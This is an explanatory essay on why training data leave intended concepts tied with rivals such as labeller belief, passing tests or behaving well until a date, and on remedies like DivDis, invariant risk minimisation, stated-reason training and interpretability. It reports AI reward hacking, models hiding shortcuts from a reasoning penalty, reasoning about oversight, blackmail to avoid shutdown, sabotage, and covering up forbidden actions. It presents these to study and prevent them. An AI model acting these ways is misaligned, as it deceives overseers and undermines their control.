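A network may keep relying on the same concept despite a few counterexamples, because it can memorise them as exceptions, as the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments probably did. But memorising takes more information as the exceptions increase, while a concept with no exceptions takes the same amount however many examples there are. This is why the description-length study and the formula from singular learning theory both favour the better-fitting concept once n is large enough.

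More data helps only if q is above zero. A billion photographs from a greenhouse that grows only red varieties contain no yellow tomatoes. If 5% of the photographs come from markets where 2% of the tomatoes are ripe and yellow, q rises to 0.1%, and every million photographs include about 1,000 counterexamples. Variety therefore matters more than size at first. The largest language models train on trillions of words from many sources, which cover yellow tomatoes, red lamps and much more unusual things, so most accidental links between two properties have counterexamples somewhere in the data.

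### Rivals that survive any amount of data

A *systematic correlate* is a rival concept that matches the intended one because of how people make the data or the labels, so more data of the same kind never separates the two.

| Intended concept | Systematic correlate | Why more data don't help |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | The labeller believes it | The labeller's belief determines the label |
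| The task is done | The task measures as done | The measurement determines the reward |
| The model behaves well | The model looks good to the grader | The grader scores only what it can see |
| The model behaves well | The model behaves well until a certain date | All training happens before that date |

For example, developers often want a model to write programs that work, but reward it for programs that pass a set of tests. If the tests miss a serious bug in 1% of tasks, a program with that bug gets full reward on those tasks. No training example counts against "passes the tests", so q is exactly zero for this rival, and it stays at zero if the developers add a million tasks scored the same way. Better tests catch more bugs, so the two concepts agree more often, but the reward still always matches "passes the better tests".

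Designers also have to decide whether to include cases in which the labeller might be wrong. If they leave these cases out, the truth and the labeller's belief agree on all the remaining ones and are tied. If they include them, the labels follow belief wherever the labeller is mistaken, and the tie becomes a structural conflict that favours belief.

Using several labellers helps up to a point. If each misses 1% of tricks and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if one trick in 1,000 fools everybody, adding labellers can't bring the error rate below 0.1%. Using varied labellers rules out "what this labeller believes" as a rival, but not "what people generally believe".

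The date is a different kind of cue because it separates training from use. No training example can come from after the model's release, so none contradicts the rule "behave well until then". Developers can put false dates in training prompts, but they can't include next year's news. Discussing networks that search for ways to get a low loss, Christiano and colleagues write that a powerful enough one would probably be able to detect whether an input could plausibly have come from its training set.

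Some models already reason about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. OpenAI calls this *metagaming* and found that it increased across alignment tests, capability tests and games. Metagaming is not harmful by itself, but a model would need it to get around safeguards that rely on monitoring or training. If a model already estimates whether anyone will grade its answer, it needs little extra computation to follow a rule that depends on that estimate.

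Still, training does not reward the extra condition in "behave well until a certain date", so a preference for simple rules counts against that rule. "Look good to the grader" is probably harder to rule out because it needs no extra condition. It applies the same way in training and in use, and it differs from "behave well" only when the grader can be fooled.

### Could better labels separate truth from belief?

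In the SmartVault example, designers want a reporter that gives the diamond's actual location, but they might get one that gives the location a human would believe. More cameras would not rule out the second reporter, because a theft hidden from all of them would still get the wrong label. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for ways to collect correct labels for cases that a human observer would get wrong. They propose three, and the second and third each respond to a failure of the one before.

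The simplest way to break a tie is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9 to hide a theft. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks for those, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The correct label is "gone", so a reporter that simulates the observer gets this example wrong, and the direct translator gets it right.

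But a reporter could simulate a better observer who checks for all 100 weaknesses and so finds number 9. Checking everything a human could think of takes far too much computation, so this reporter would sometimes fail too. Christiano and colleagues reply that it would fail only where the direct translator also fails. If the system correctly predicted a normal-looking video, it must have been able to work out the trick, and a reporter with the same ability could too. The two reporters are then tied again. They give different answers when the AI hides a theft by using a fact about transistors that no human knows.

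The natural response is to teach humans about transistors. In the next proposal, AI assistants do research and explain the results, so that the operator can devise and label tricks that no unaided person would understand. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and work as well as they can. Even then, gradient descent may learn some facts with much less computation than it takes to discover and explain them. A future network might predict how proteins fold, for instance, with a fraction of the computation needed by a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more computation than training the vault's AI without safeguards. Within that limit, the predictor could learn things that humans still don't understand, and a reporter that used only the best available human understanding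 would fit every label.

The last proposal, *imitative generalization*, drops the explanations and uses a search procedure to find the change to a person's picture of the world that would let that person, with AI help, make the best predictions. The person adopts the new picture, operates the vault and labels the results. This could close the gap between human research and gradient descent. But the picture that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, or it may keep the words and change their meaning. The person could then predict the video very well and still not know how to answer the question.

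Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the program that simulates our universe. The program would predict everything, but someone would still have to find the people and the diamonds in it. They think the right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it. But nobody has described how to recognise it for every possible model, and without such a description the designers still have to train a reporter on examples that a human simulator also fits.

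These are again worst cases, and they become more unusual with each proposal, from an AI that knows some physics we don't to one whose model of the world contains nothing that corresponds to diamonds. The rival concept also gets closer to the truth, moving from what an observer believes to what well-informed people could come to believe. What well-informed people could come to believe is close enough to the truth for many practical questions. It fails when a system acts on knowledge that people could not acquire in time, which is also when they would most need an honest answer.

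### How label errors turn a tie into a preference

Labels that contain human mistakes give the human simulator a lower loss than the direct translator, and a few of them can outweigh a strong inductive bias. Suppose that both reporters give 99% probability to the answer they favour. On a mistaken label, the human simulator gave 99% to the label and the direct translator gave it 1%, so by Bayes' rule each such label multiplies the odds in favour of the human simulator by 99. If the inductive bias favoured the direct translator by a million to one, four mistakes would be enough to reverse this:

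99⁴ / 1,000,000 ≈ 96

The odds would then be about 96 to one in favour of the human simulator. This calculation describes ideal Bayesian learning. Gradient descent may react less sharply, but it would still shift towards the human simulator.

More data now makes the designers' problem worse. If labellers make one predictable mistake per million labels, a billion labels include about 1,000 that contradict the direct translator and none that contradict the human simulator. A network could keep the direct translator and memorise the mistakes as exceptions, but recording which 1,000 of the billion labels are wrong takes about 21,000 bits. If the network can represent the pattern in human mistakes in fewer bits than that, the human simulator is the simpler solution.

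Only predictable mistakes have this effect. If a labeller occasionally presses the wrong button, neither reporter can predict it, and both incur the same loss. But when a trick reliably fools people, a reporter that models human reasoning can predict the wrong label they will give, so its loss is lower.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Training could compare each answer with an alternative, and penalise it only if a human is confident that it is worse. Labellers would then do no damage in cases where they are unsure.
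- An AI critic could point out how the labeller might be wrong. The labeller could decline to judge many cases, as long as enough clear ones remained.
- A reporter that learns from fewer examples tolerates a higher error rate. If 10,000 labels are enough, the rate has to be well below one in 10,000, which is far easier to achieve than one in a billion.
- Developers could look for the few examples that have the most influence on how the reporter answers confusing questions, and then check or discard them.

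Each remedy has a weakness. For example, a capable critic might talk people into doubting anything, and some ways of learning from fewer examples could favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues still regard label errors as the lesser problem. A training method that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect would also work despite a few errors.

### A penalty that two policies could avoid

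*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a recent Google training run in which a grader scored what the model revealed. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A shortcut here is a solution that earns the reward without doing the task, such as a program with the expected test answers written into it.

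The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). They describe a small run that was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Use of terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

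The 61% drop is in how often certain terms appeared, not in how many shortcuts the model openly took. Suppose, as a rough guide, that the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. Of every 100 shortcuts at the beginning, about 11 were silent and 89 mentioned. At the end there would be 126, with about 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent shortcuts would have increased about fourfold, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only about a tenth.

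The penalty did not separate two policies, "don't take shortcuts" and "take shortcuts without writing about them", because neither produces reasoning that mentions a shortcut. The two policies probably still earned different total rewards. A shortcut can earn points for a task that the model would otherwise fail, and then the silent policy scores higher. The penalty removed this advantage only for shortcuts that the model wrote about.

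In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because training on a flawed reward can produce those without any penalty.

Other accidents of this kind seem to have done less damage. During the training of some recent OpenAI models, the AI graders could also see the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which includes evidence that the reasoning remained as useful for monitoring as before ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning). This may be because the effect depends on what the grader scores. A grader that sees the reasoning but mainly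 rewards correct answers puts little pressure on a model to leave anything out of it, whereas a penalty for shortcuts directly favours reasoning that doesn't mention them.

### Does the world offer only a few concepts?

The most hopeful view of large datasets is the *natural-abstraction hypothesis*, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It holds that the structure of the world makes certain concepts useful to almost any learner. For example, someone who knows that an object is a tree can predict its bark, roots and shade, and how it will look next year. A learner that has to predict many things about trees will therefore probably form something like our concept of a tree, whatever its architecture. A concept that covers trees only until next March, or trees together with half of all lampposts, would be less useful for prediction and harder to represent. If this is right, broad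 data leave only a few serious candidates for any intended concept.

Christiano and colleagues see some merit in this. The predictor already has to understand what is happening in the vault, and they find it plausible that the most natural way to answer questions is to translate that understanding into human terms. They also point out that researchers can recognise some of the structures inside large language models but can't recognise many others, and that models might become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities.

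Even if the hypothesis is true, it helps little with systematic rivals, though it is a good reason not to worry about bizarre ones. "What people believe" is itself a natural concept. Anyone who wants to predict what people will say or do needs it, and language models learn mainly by predicting what people write. "Looks good to the grader" is just as useful to a model whose reward depends on a grader.

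### What robust agents must know

A theorem about *causal models* supports part of the hopeful view. A causal model describes what affects what, so it can predict the effects of interventions. A causal model of the greenhouse would include the facts that ripening changes a tomato's colour and that a red lamp changes how the tomato looks without ripening it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider agents whose regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) stays low across a large set of changes to their environment. They prove that any such agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. If the agent always chooses optimally, the model is exact.

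The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's choices. A simplified case gives the idea. Suppose that a robot can see only whether a tomato looks red. It earns 1 for picking a ripe tomato, loses 1 for picking an unripe one, and gets 0 for leaving it. An experimenter changes the share of ripe tomatoes, s, and tells the robot each time. The best policy is to pick a red-looking tomato when

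s × P(red | ripe) > (1 − s) × P(red | unripe)

If the robot starts picking red tomatoes once s passes 0.2, the two sides must be equal there, so ripe tomatoes are four times (0.8/0.2) as likely to look red as unripe ones. The robot must have this information in some form to switch at the right point. Richens and Everitt used the same approach to recover causal relations in synthetic data from an agent's choices. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes two extensions from 2025, one to sequences of decisions and one to agents that can reach many goals in a fixed environment.

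The theorem assumes an agent that already does well when circumstances change. It doesn't imply that large datasets produce such agents. A robot that relies on redness can get a perfect training score and still fail under a red lamp, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

The theorem also concerns what an agent knows. Regret compares an agent's reward with the best possible reward, so the reward has to be specified before regret can be measured. Suppose one robot aims for ripe tomatoes and another aims for tomatoes that its supervisor will call ripe. To succeed in many different greenhouses, both have to know how ripeness, variety and lighting affect colour. The second also has to know how the supervisor judges ripeness. Both could have an excellent causal model that includes ripeness, but only the first would use it to pick ripe tomatoes when the supervisor is looking at a misleading picture.

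Richens and Everitt helped to prove a second theorem that makes this limit precise, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies agents that choose the best policy under every change to their environment, which is as robust as an agent can be. One of its examples is an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no measurements of sunshine, so their feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun shone. An honest agent reports its own best estimate of the sunshine, while another agent gives the answer the evaluators would judge correct.

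Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Any method that does not select between equally robust agents may produce the one that simulates the evaluators. The theorem doesn't establish how often training would go wrong, but it does show that demanding more capability, however much, is not enough to secure honesty.

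### When a larger vocabulary favours the rule

Variety can also help without supplying counterexamples. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks to complete patterns of arbitrary symbols. With words in place of the symbols, the answer to "cat pen cat, dog cup" is "dog", because the example repeats its first word, and the answer to "cat pen pen, dog cup" is "cup", because the example repeats its second.

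In the most biased version of the training data, half of the symbols appeared only in the first role and the other half only in the second. For example, "cat" and "dog" would always come first in their pairs, and "pen" and "cup" second. A network could then fit every training example by ignoring the repetition and looking only at the third word. If it is a first-role word such as "cat", the answer is the first word of the new pair. If it is a second-role word such as "pen", the answer is the second.

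The stress test swapped the roles. "Pen cat pen, cup dog" should give "cup", but the shortcut treats "pen" as a second-role word and gives "dog". Networks with a vocabulary of 100 symbols did almost perfectly on ordinary examples but failed this test. Networks with much larger vocabularies passed it, although their training data were just as biased. Both kinds trained on five million examples, so the difference came from variety, not quantity.

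The likely reason is that the shortcut requires the network to store the role of every symbol, which takes at least 100 bits for 100 symbols and 10,000 bits for 10,000, while comparing the third symbol with the first two takes the same machinery for any vocabulary. Each symbol also appears in only about 2,000 training examples when there are 10,000 symbols, compared with 200,000 when there are 100, so the network has less opportunity to learn its role. Networks without attention, the mechanism that lets transformers compare different positions in a text, showed the same pattern, so the result isn't specific to transformers.

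Network size also affects which solution is learned first. With only 50 symbols and no bias, a network with 86 million parameters first learned a solution based on the statistics of individual symbols, and showed signs of the general rule only after much longer training. A network with half a million parameters showed those signs as soon as it could do the task. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. They caution that it is unclear how such effects would work in large models trained on mixed data in several stages.

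Varied data should help against rival concepts that amount to a long list, because variety makes the list longer even when no example contradicts it. "What the labeller believes" is probably not such a list. A model that has learned from human writing can apply its understanding of people to a new topic, just as it can apply its understanding of the facts, so adding topics may increase the complexity of "what the labeller believes" and "what is true" about equally.

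## Can added data or stated reasons break the tie?

Added data break a tie if they include inputs on which the intended concept and its rival disagree, labelled according to the intended concept. A few such labels can be enough to choose between two finished models, but changing what a network has already learned usually takes many more. Training a language model on the reasons for good behaviour has also improved how it acts in situations unlike its training examples, though the gains are often narrow. All these methods require someone to supply information that the original data lacked.

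### Labelled disagreement inputs

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a thin drain into the chest. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) mentions a chest X-ray dataset in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain. A classifier trained on these images can learn to look for the drain, and it then does worse on patients still waiting for treatment.

An X-ray of a patient with an untreated collapsed lung shows no chest drain, so a model that relies on the lung and one that relies on the drain will disagree on it. One correct label is enough to choose between them. If 5% of labels are wrong, independently of each other, the majority of three labels picks the wrong model less than 1% of the time. The number of labels needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. At best, each yes-or-no label rules out half of the remaining candidates, so five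 labels can be enough for 20 candidates.

Retraining a network takes more labels than choosing between networks, because a large network can memorise a few exceptions. In the maze experiments, choosing levels by regret let agents learn from rarer disagreements than ordinary training could use.

Designers usually have to suspect a rival before they can collect examples against it. Someone who suspects redness will add yellow tomatoes, but if these are as large as the other ripe ones, size will still match ripeness. More varied examples can rule out rivals that nobody has listed. Suppose that nine properties match ripeness throughout the training photographs, and that the designers find ten tomatoes for which each property is as likely to give the wrong answer as the right one. Each rival then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, and the chance that any of the nine does so is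 below 1%. The designers still have to find tomatoes in which these properties vary, and judge ripeness without relying on them, for example by cutting the tomatoes open.

### Using unlabelled inputs to find the disagreement

Unlabelled inputs are often much cheaper than labelled ones. A hospital that has just bought a classifier has plenty of its own scans, even if no expert has labelled them. Lee and colleagues use such inputs in a method called DivDis. In their running example, every cow in the labelled pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could use either the animal or the background. The unlabelled pictures include some cows in the desert. The method has five steps:

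1. Developers build a network with several final layers, called heads, which share all the earlier layers but give separate answers.
2. Training pushes every head to fit the labelled pictures.
3. Training also penalises any two heads whose answers on the unlabelled pictures are statistically related.
4. A program ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads disagree, and a person labels the few at the top.
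5. The developers keep the head that gets the most of these right.

The penalty in step 3 is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other:

I = sum over all pairs of answers of p(both) × log [p(both) / (p(first) × p(second))]

Here p(both) is how often the heads give that pair of answers, and p(first) and p(second) are how often each head gives its answer in the pair. Suppose all four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the unlabelled pictures, and that the first head uses the background.

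| What the second head uses | How often the heads agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| The background | 100% | 0.69 |
| The background, with its answers reversed | 0% | 0.69 |
| The animal | 50% | 0 |

DivDis minimizes the mutual information between the two heads' answers on the new pictures, rather than simply rewarding disagreement. If it only rewarded disagreement, the second head could fit the labelled pictures by their background, as the first does, and reverse its answers on the new ones. The heads would then disagree about every new picture, although both used the background. A head that called every new picture a cow would have zero mutual information with the first head, so a further penalty keeps the share of "cow" answers close to a figure the developers set.

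Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds. In the hardest version, every waterbird in the training set appears against water and every landbird against land, so the two concepts are exactly tied. The score is a classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classifies worst. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%, while a pair of independently trained networks scored 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better network of that pair raised the score only to 36.0%, since labels can't select the intended concept if none of the candidates relies on it.

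In tests with exact ties, DivDis with four labels also did better than two other methods did with 128. One added the labelled images to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the last layer of an already trained network. On the pictures that combine a digit with a vehicle, a single label was enough to pick the better head, and DivDis got over 75% right while the standard methods did no better than guessing. On microscope images from a hospital that was not in the labelled data, it recognised tumours with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

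The results were weaker on a set of face photographs in which the rival usually, but not always, matched the label. DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group. An older method scored 81.1% when developers could tune it with group labels and 40.6% when they couldn't.

DivDis also depends on which unlabelled pictures the developers have. If none shows a cow in the desert, the animal and the background agree on all of them, and no head can gain by switching to the animal. A weaker form of the problem arises if 90% of the unlabelled animals stand on their usual background. The mutual information between an animal head and a background head is then 0.37, so DivDis penalises the pair of heads that the developers want. The penalty favours a second head that is unrelated to the background, but the animal is correlated with the background.

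In the SmartVault, unlabelled inputs are easy to generate because the system can propose any number of plans. One head might report the diamond's location and another what a human would believe. Ranking plans by how much the heads disagree would then bring well-hidden thefts to a person's attention, but that person sees only the video and would label the diamond as still there. The developers could instead reject every plan on which the heads disagree. However, training pushes the heads to disagree, so they would probably disagree about many harmless plans too.

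### Training many models that fit equally well

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, obtain different models by comparing how they respond to small changes in the input. A model's *input gradient* lists how fast its output would change if each input value rose slightly. If two models respond to unrelated changes, their input gradients are at right angles, so Teney and colleagues penalise the squared cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that one tomato classifier has a slope of 3 for redness and 1 for ripeness, while another has slopes of 1 and 0. The penalty is

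(3 × 1 + 1 × 0)² / [(3² + 1²) × (1² + 0²)] = 0.9

If one model used only redness and the other only ripeness, it would be zero.

Models can satisfy this penalty too easily, because a picture has so many pixels that many models can differ just by each relying on a different single pixel. Teney and colleagues therefore use unlabelled pictures to estimate which changes occur in natural images, and add a penalty for sensitivity to any other change.

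They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Each picture predicts the label perfectly in training, but only one of them still does in each of the four test sets. The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each test set, averaged over the four test sets.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.5% |
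| 1,024 models with the right-angle penalty alone | 71.9% |
| Eight models with both penalties | 76.2% |
| Both penalties, then further training and merging of models | 85.4% |
| Training directly on each test condition | 85.5% |

Models trained in the ordinary way relied on the handwritten digit and scored little better than chance on the other three test sets. When trained with both penalties, different models specialised in different parts of the collage.

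These figures assume that someone already knows which model is best for each test set. Teney and colleagues had the same problem with the tumour images. They kept a trained network fixed and trained only new final layers, the best of which raised accuracy at a new hospital from 68.4% to 82.5%. However, the best model for that hospital was usually not the best one for the other hospital data they held back. They could predict the models' accuracy at the new hospital almost exactly using labels for 1% of its images, fewer than 1,000.

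An expert could also inspect which features each model uses, but the right features depend on the task. Shape is a better guide than colour for most objects, though colour might be better for traffic signs. No penalty on the models can supply this knowledge of the task.

Developers can still use the method to discover a rival concept that nobody suspected. If several models with different input gradients all fit the data well, the data don't determine which feature to use. Teney and colleagues suggest that the number of models that reach a low loss could measure the degree of underspecification, but they leave a proper test to later work.

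### Training in several environments

Developers can also record where each example came from and favour relations that hold in every place. *Invariant risk minimization*, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features from which the same rule gives the best predictions in every training environment. Suppose that two greenhouses supply equal numbers of photographs, half of them of ripe tomatoes, and that redness and skin texture give the right answer at these rates:

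| Property | Greenhouse 1 | Greenhouse 2 | Both together | A new greenhouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redness | 95% | 75% | 85% | 10% |
| Texture | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If a model has to choose one property, ordinary training on all the photographs favours redness. A method that looks for a relation that is stable across greenhouses rejects redness, because a red tomato is ripe 95% of the time in one greenhouse and 75% in the other. It keeps texture, which also works in the new greenhouse. The method does this without anyone having to suspect redness in advance. The deciding information comes from the people who collected photographs in places where redness predicts ripeness to different degrees, and who recorded where each photograph was taken.

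The example is a structural conflict, since redness scores better on the combined data. In an exact tie, redness would be right for every tomato in both greenhouses, so it would be as stable as ripeness. Lee and colleagues object that invariant risk minimization and similar methods each learn only one function, so they can't resolve a case where two different features both fit. More environments don't help against a systematic correlate either, because its relation to the label is the same in all of them.

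Two unstable cues can also combine into one that looks stable. Suppose that redness is right 95% of the time in the first greenhouse and 75% in the second, that size is right 75% of the time in the first and 95% in the second, and that the two cues make independent errors. Both cues are then right for 71.25% of tomatoes in either greenhouse, and both are wrong for 1.25%. If a model counts how many of the two cues point to "ripe", that count has the same relation to ripeness in both greenhouses. Data from a third greenhouse where both cues are poor would show that the relation isn't stable.

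The method can also reject the intended concept if skin texture is a better guide for one variety than for another, because its relation to the label then varies too. Large networks can also memorise their training examples. The loss is then close to zero in every environment, so the method can no longer use differences between environments to identify which relations are stable.

### Telling a model the reasons

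An example of good behaviour doesn't specify the reason for it, so another approach is to state the reason in the training text. In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated how to correct this in Anthropic's Claude models.

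They attribute the misbehavior to a gap in the earlier safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, so it fit both "behave well" and "behave well in conversation". In the scenarios, the model could also use tools and act by itself. They think it then fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

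Kutasov and colleagues first generated scenarios with a temptation similar to the one in the test and trained on about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted it. For a second version, they added an instruction while generating the responses, such as to act openly and respect established rules, and removed it before training. The AI still resisted, but now tended to explain its ethical reasons.

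In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should need less human approval. The AI discusses the risks and suggests alternatives, but leaves the decision to the people responsible. A Claude model then rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

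| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (pieces of text) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting | not given | 19% |

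The advice data achieved the same result as the largest direct dataset with one 28th of the text. Its effects also generalized better. Training directly on temptations similar to those in the test improved test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on the advice data did best in an audit of overall misaligned behaviour. Direct training can therefore leave developers worse informed, because it removes the misbehaviour they were measuring but little of the rest.

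Two of Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on similar temptations and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

### Documents and stories

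Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution before the model learned to hold conversations. They used Claude to write documents like those in pretraining data, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, that discuss the constitution. They also had it write stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail or similar temptations. The stories often described a character's reasons as well as its actions.

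Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the set grew, up to about 350 million tokens. Adding roughly 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

Behaviour in the scenarios improved faster when the researchers made their conversation-based training more varied by adding descriptions of tools, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. This fits the idea that the original data had not ruled out a rival concept, "behave well in conversations without tools".

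The outside information in these experiments is a written account of what the designers want and why. Anthropic supplied it in the constitution, and Claude turned it into millions of tokens of training text. Writing such an account is much easier than listing every rival concept, but it works only if the account is right and the model interprets it correctly.

It isn't clear that the reasons themselves produced the improvement, because the instructions that made the AI explain its ethics probably changed its responses in other ways too. The advice responses discussed ethical dilemmas even before the final rewriting, but the rate was 19% without that step, so the quality of the reasoning or some other feature of the rewritten text must matter a lot.

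Stated reasons can break a tie because the loss scores them along with the decision. A model that refuses to blackmail only in scenes that resemble the training scenarios can match the decisions in the training data, but it may do worse at predicting an explanation of why blackmail wrongs the victim. Training on the explanation therefore favours a model that represents why blackmail is wrong. The loss still can't distinguish a model that acts on these reasons from one that only states them when the text calls for them.

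The advice data never showed the AI itself facing such a choice, so the better behaviour in the scenarios is evidence that the training affected more than the model's explanations. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### How far the improvements carry over

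Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, gave a more pessimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

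The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found datasets whose effects reached well beyond their subject, but they tried many variants, and the most obvious one failed the audits. They tested mainly older models on a limited set of scenarios. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating. In that case, the reward favours the wrong concept, and an explanation of good behaviour has to counteract it.

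*Returning to ARC*, an essay on the state of alignment research, calls the available tools for controlling how models generalise "very crude". It gives a 20–30% chance, explicitly as a guess, that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

Training against specific failures can carry over to new tests and models, however. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents had to improve a model's results on several safety tests at once while largely preserving its abilities. The best methods also reduced the failures on a held-out test, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several tests may have helped, because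 a quirk that satisfies one test is less likely to satisfy them all. But people had already identified each of the ten failures and built tests for it, so the agents never had to discover a rival concept that nobody had thought of.

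## Can looking inside the network break the tie?

Looking inside a network can break a tie that the training loss cannot, because two networks can give the same outputs while computing them from different internal values. In small experiments, researchers have found a rival concept inside a model and removed it without using any labelled inputs on which the two concepts disagree. They succeeded mainly with rivals that people can easily recognise, such as gender. A rival such as "what people believe" may be as hard to tell from the truth by looking inside the network as by looking at its outputs.

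### What the internals add

In the earlier tomato example, redness was three times as strong a signal as ripeness, and gradient descent gave the two concepts weights of 0.3 and 0.1. A second network, with weights of 0 and 1, uses only ripeness. Both networks output 1 for every ripe red tomato.

Suppose an experimenter shows both networks a ripe red tomato and sets the internal value for redness to zero. The first network's output falls from 1 to 0.1, while the second network's output stays at 1. This result changes the odds between the two networks, which the loss could not do, and the experiment doesn't require a yellow tomato.

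The test works because it makes the two concepts disagree inside the network, with ripeness present and redness absent, a state that no training photograph produces. But the experimenter has to know which internal value represents redness, and training doesn't label those values.

How researchers read the internal values also matters. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) compares networks that learned to compute the same logical formula by different routes, much as "a and (b or c)" always gives the same answer as "(a and b) or (a and c)". When the researchers used linear formulas to match internal values to the steps of each route, they found differences between the networks. With flexible nonlinear formulas, the differences almost vanished, and a network that had learned one route seemed to fit either. If a method can find any calculation in any network, it can't show which of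 two calculations a network uses.

### Classifiers that behave identically

In 2024, the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks described a simplified version of the problem, *discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers*. Two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, are behaviourally identical on a distribution D if

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every input x from D

One of the two classifiers reaches its answers in the intended way and the other doesn't. The task is to work out which will be more accurate on a wider distribution, where they sometimes disagree. A researcher may use labelled examples from D and study the classifiers' internal values, but may not use labelled inputs on which the classifiers disagree. Unlabelled inputs of this kind are available only in the relaxed version of the task, not in the hard version.

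DivDis, which trains several heads to disagree, needs the unlabelled inputs of the relaxed version and then a few labels to choose a head. The hard version is closer to the situation of a developer who can't produce the cases that matter, such as a theft that fools every human observer.

### Removing gender from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for the hard version. The task was to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender and profession were exactly tied. The classifier was a linear formula on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters.

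A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so its role is hard to name. Marks and colleagues therefore used *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a layer's internal values as a sum of features:

internal values = f₁ × v₁ + f₂ × v₂ + … + a constant + an error

Each v is a fixed direction, and each f measures how active that feature is on the current input. The dictionary holds 64 times as many features as the layer has values. Training penalises both the error and the total activity, so only a few features are active at a time. People find these features easier to interpret than single units.

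SHIFT then has four steps:

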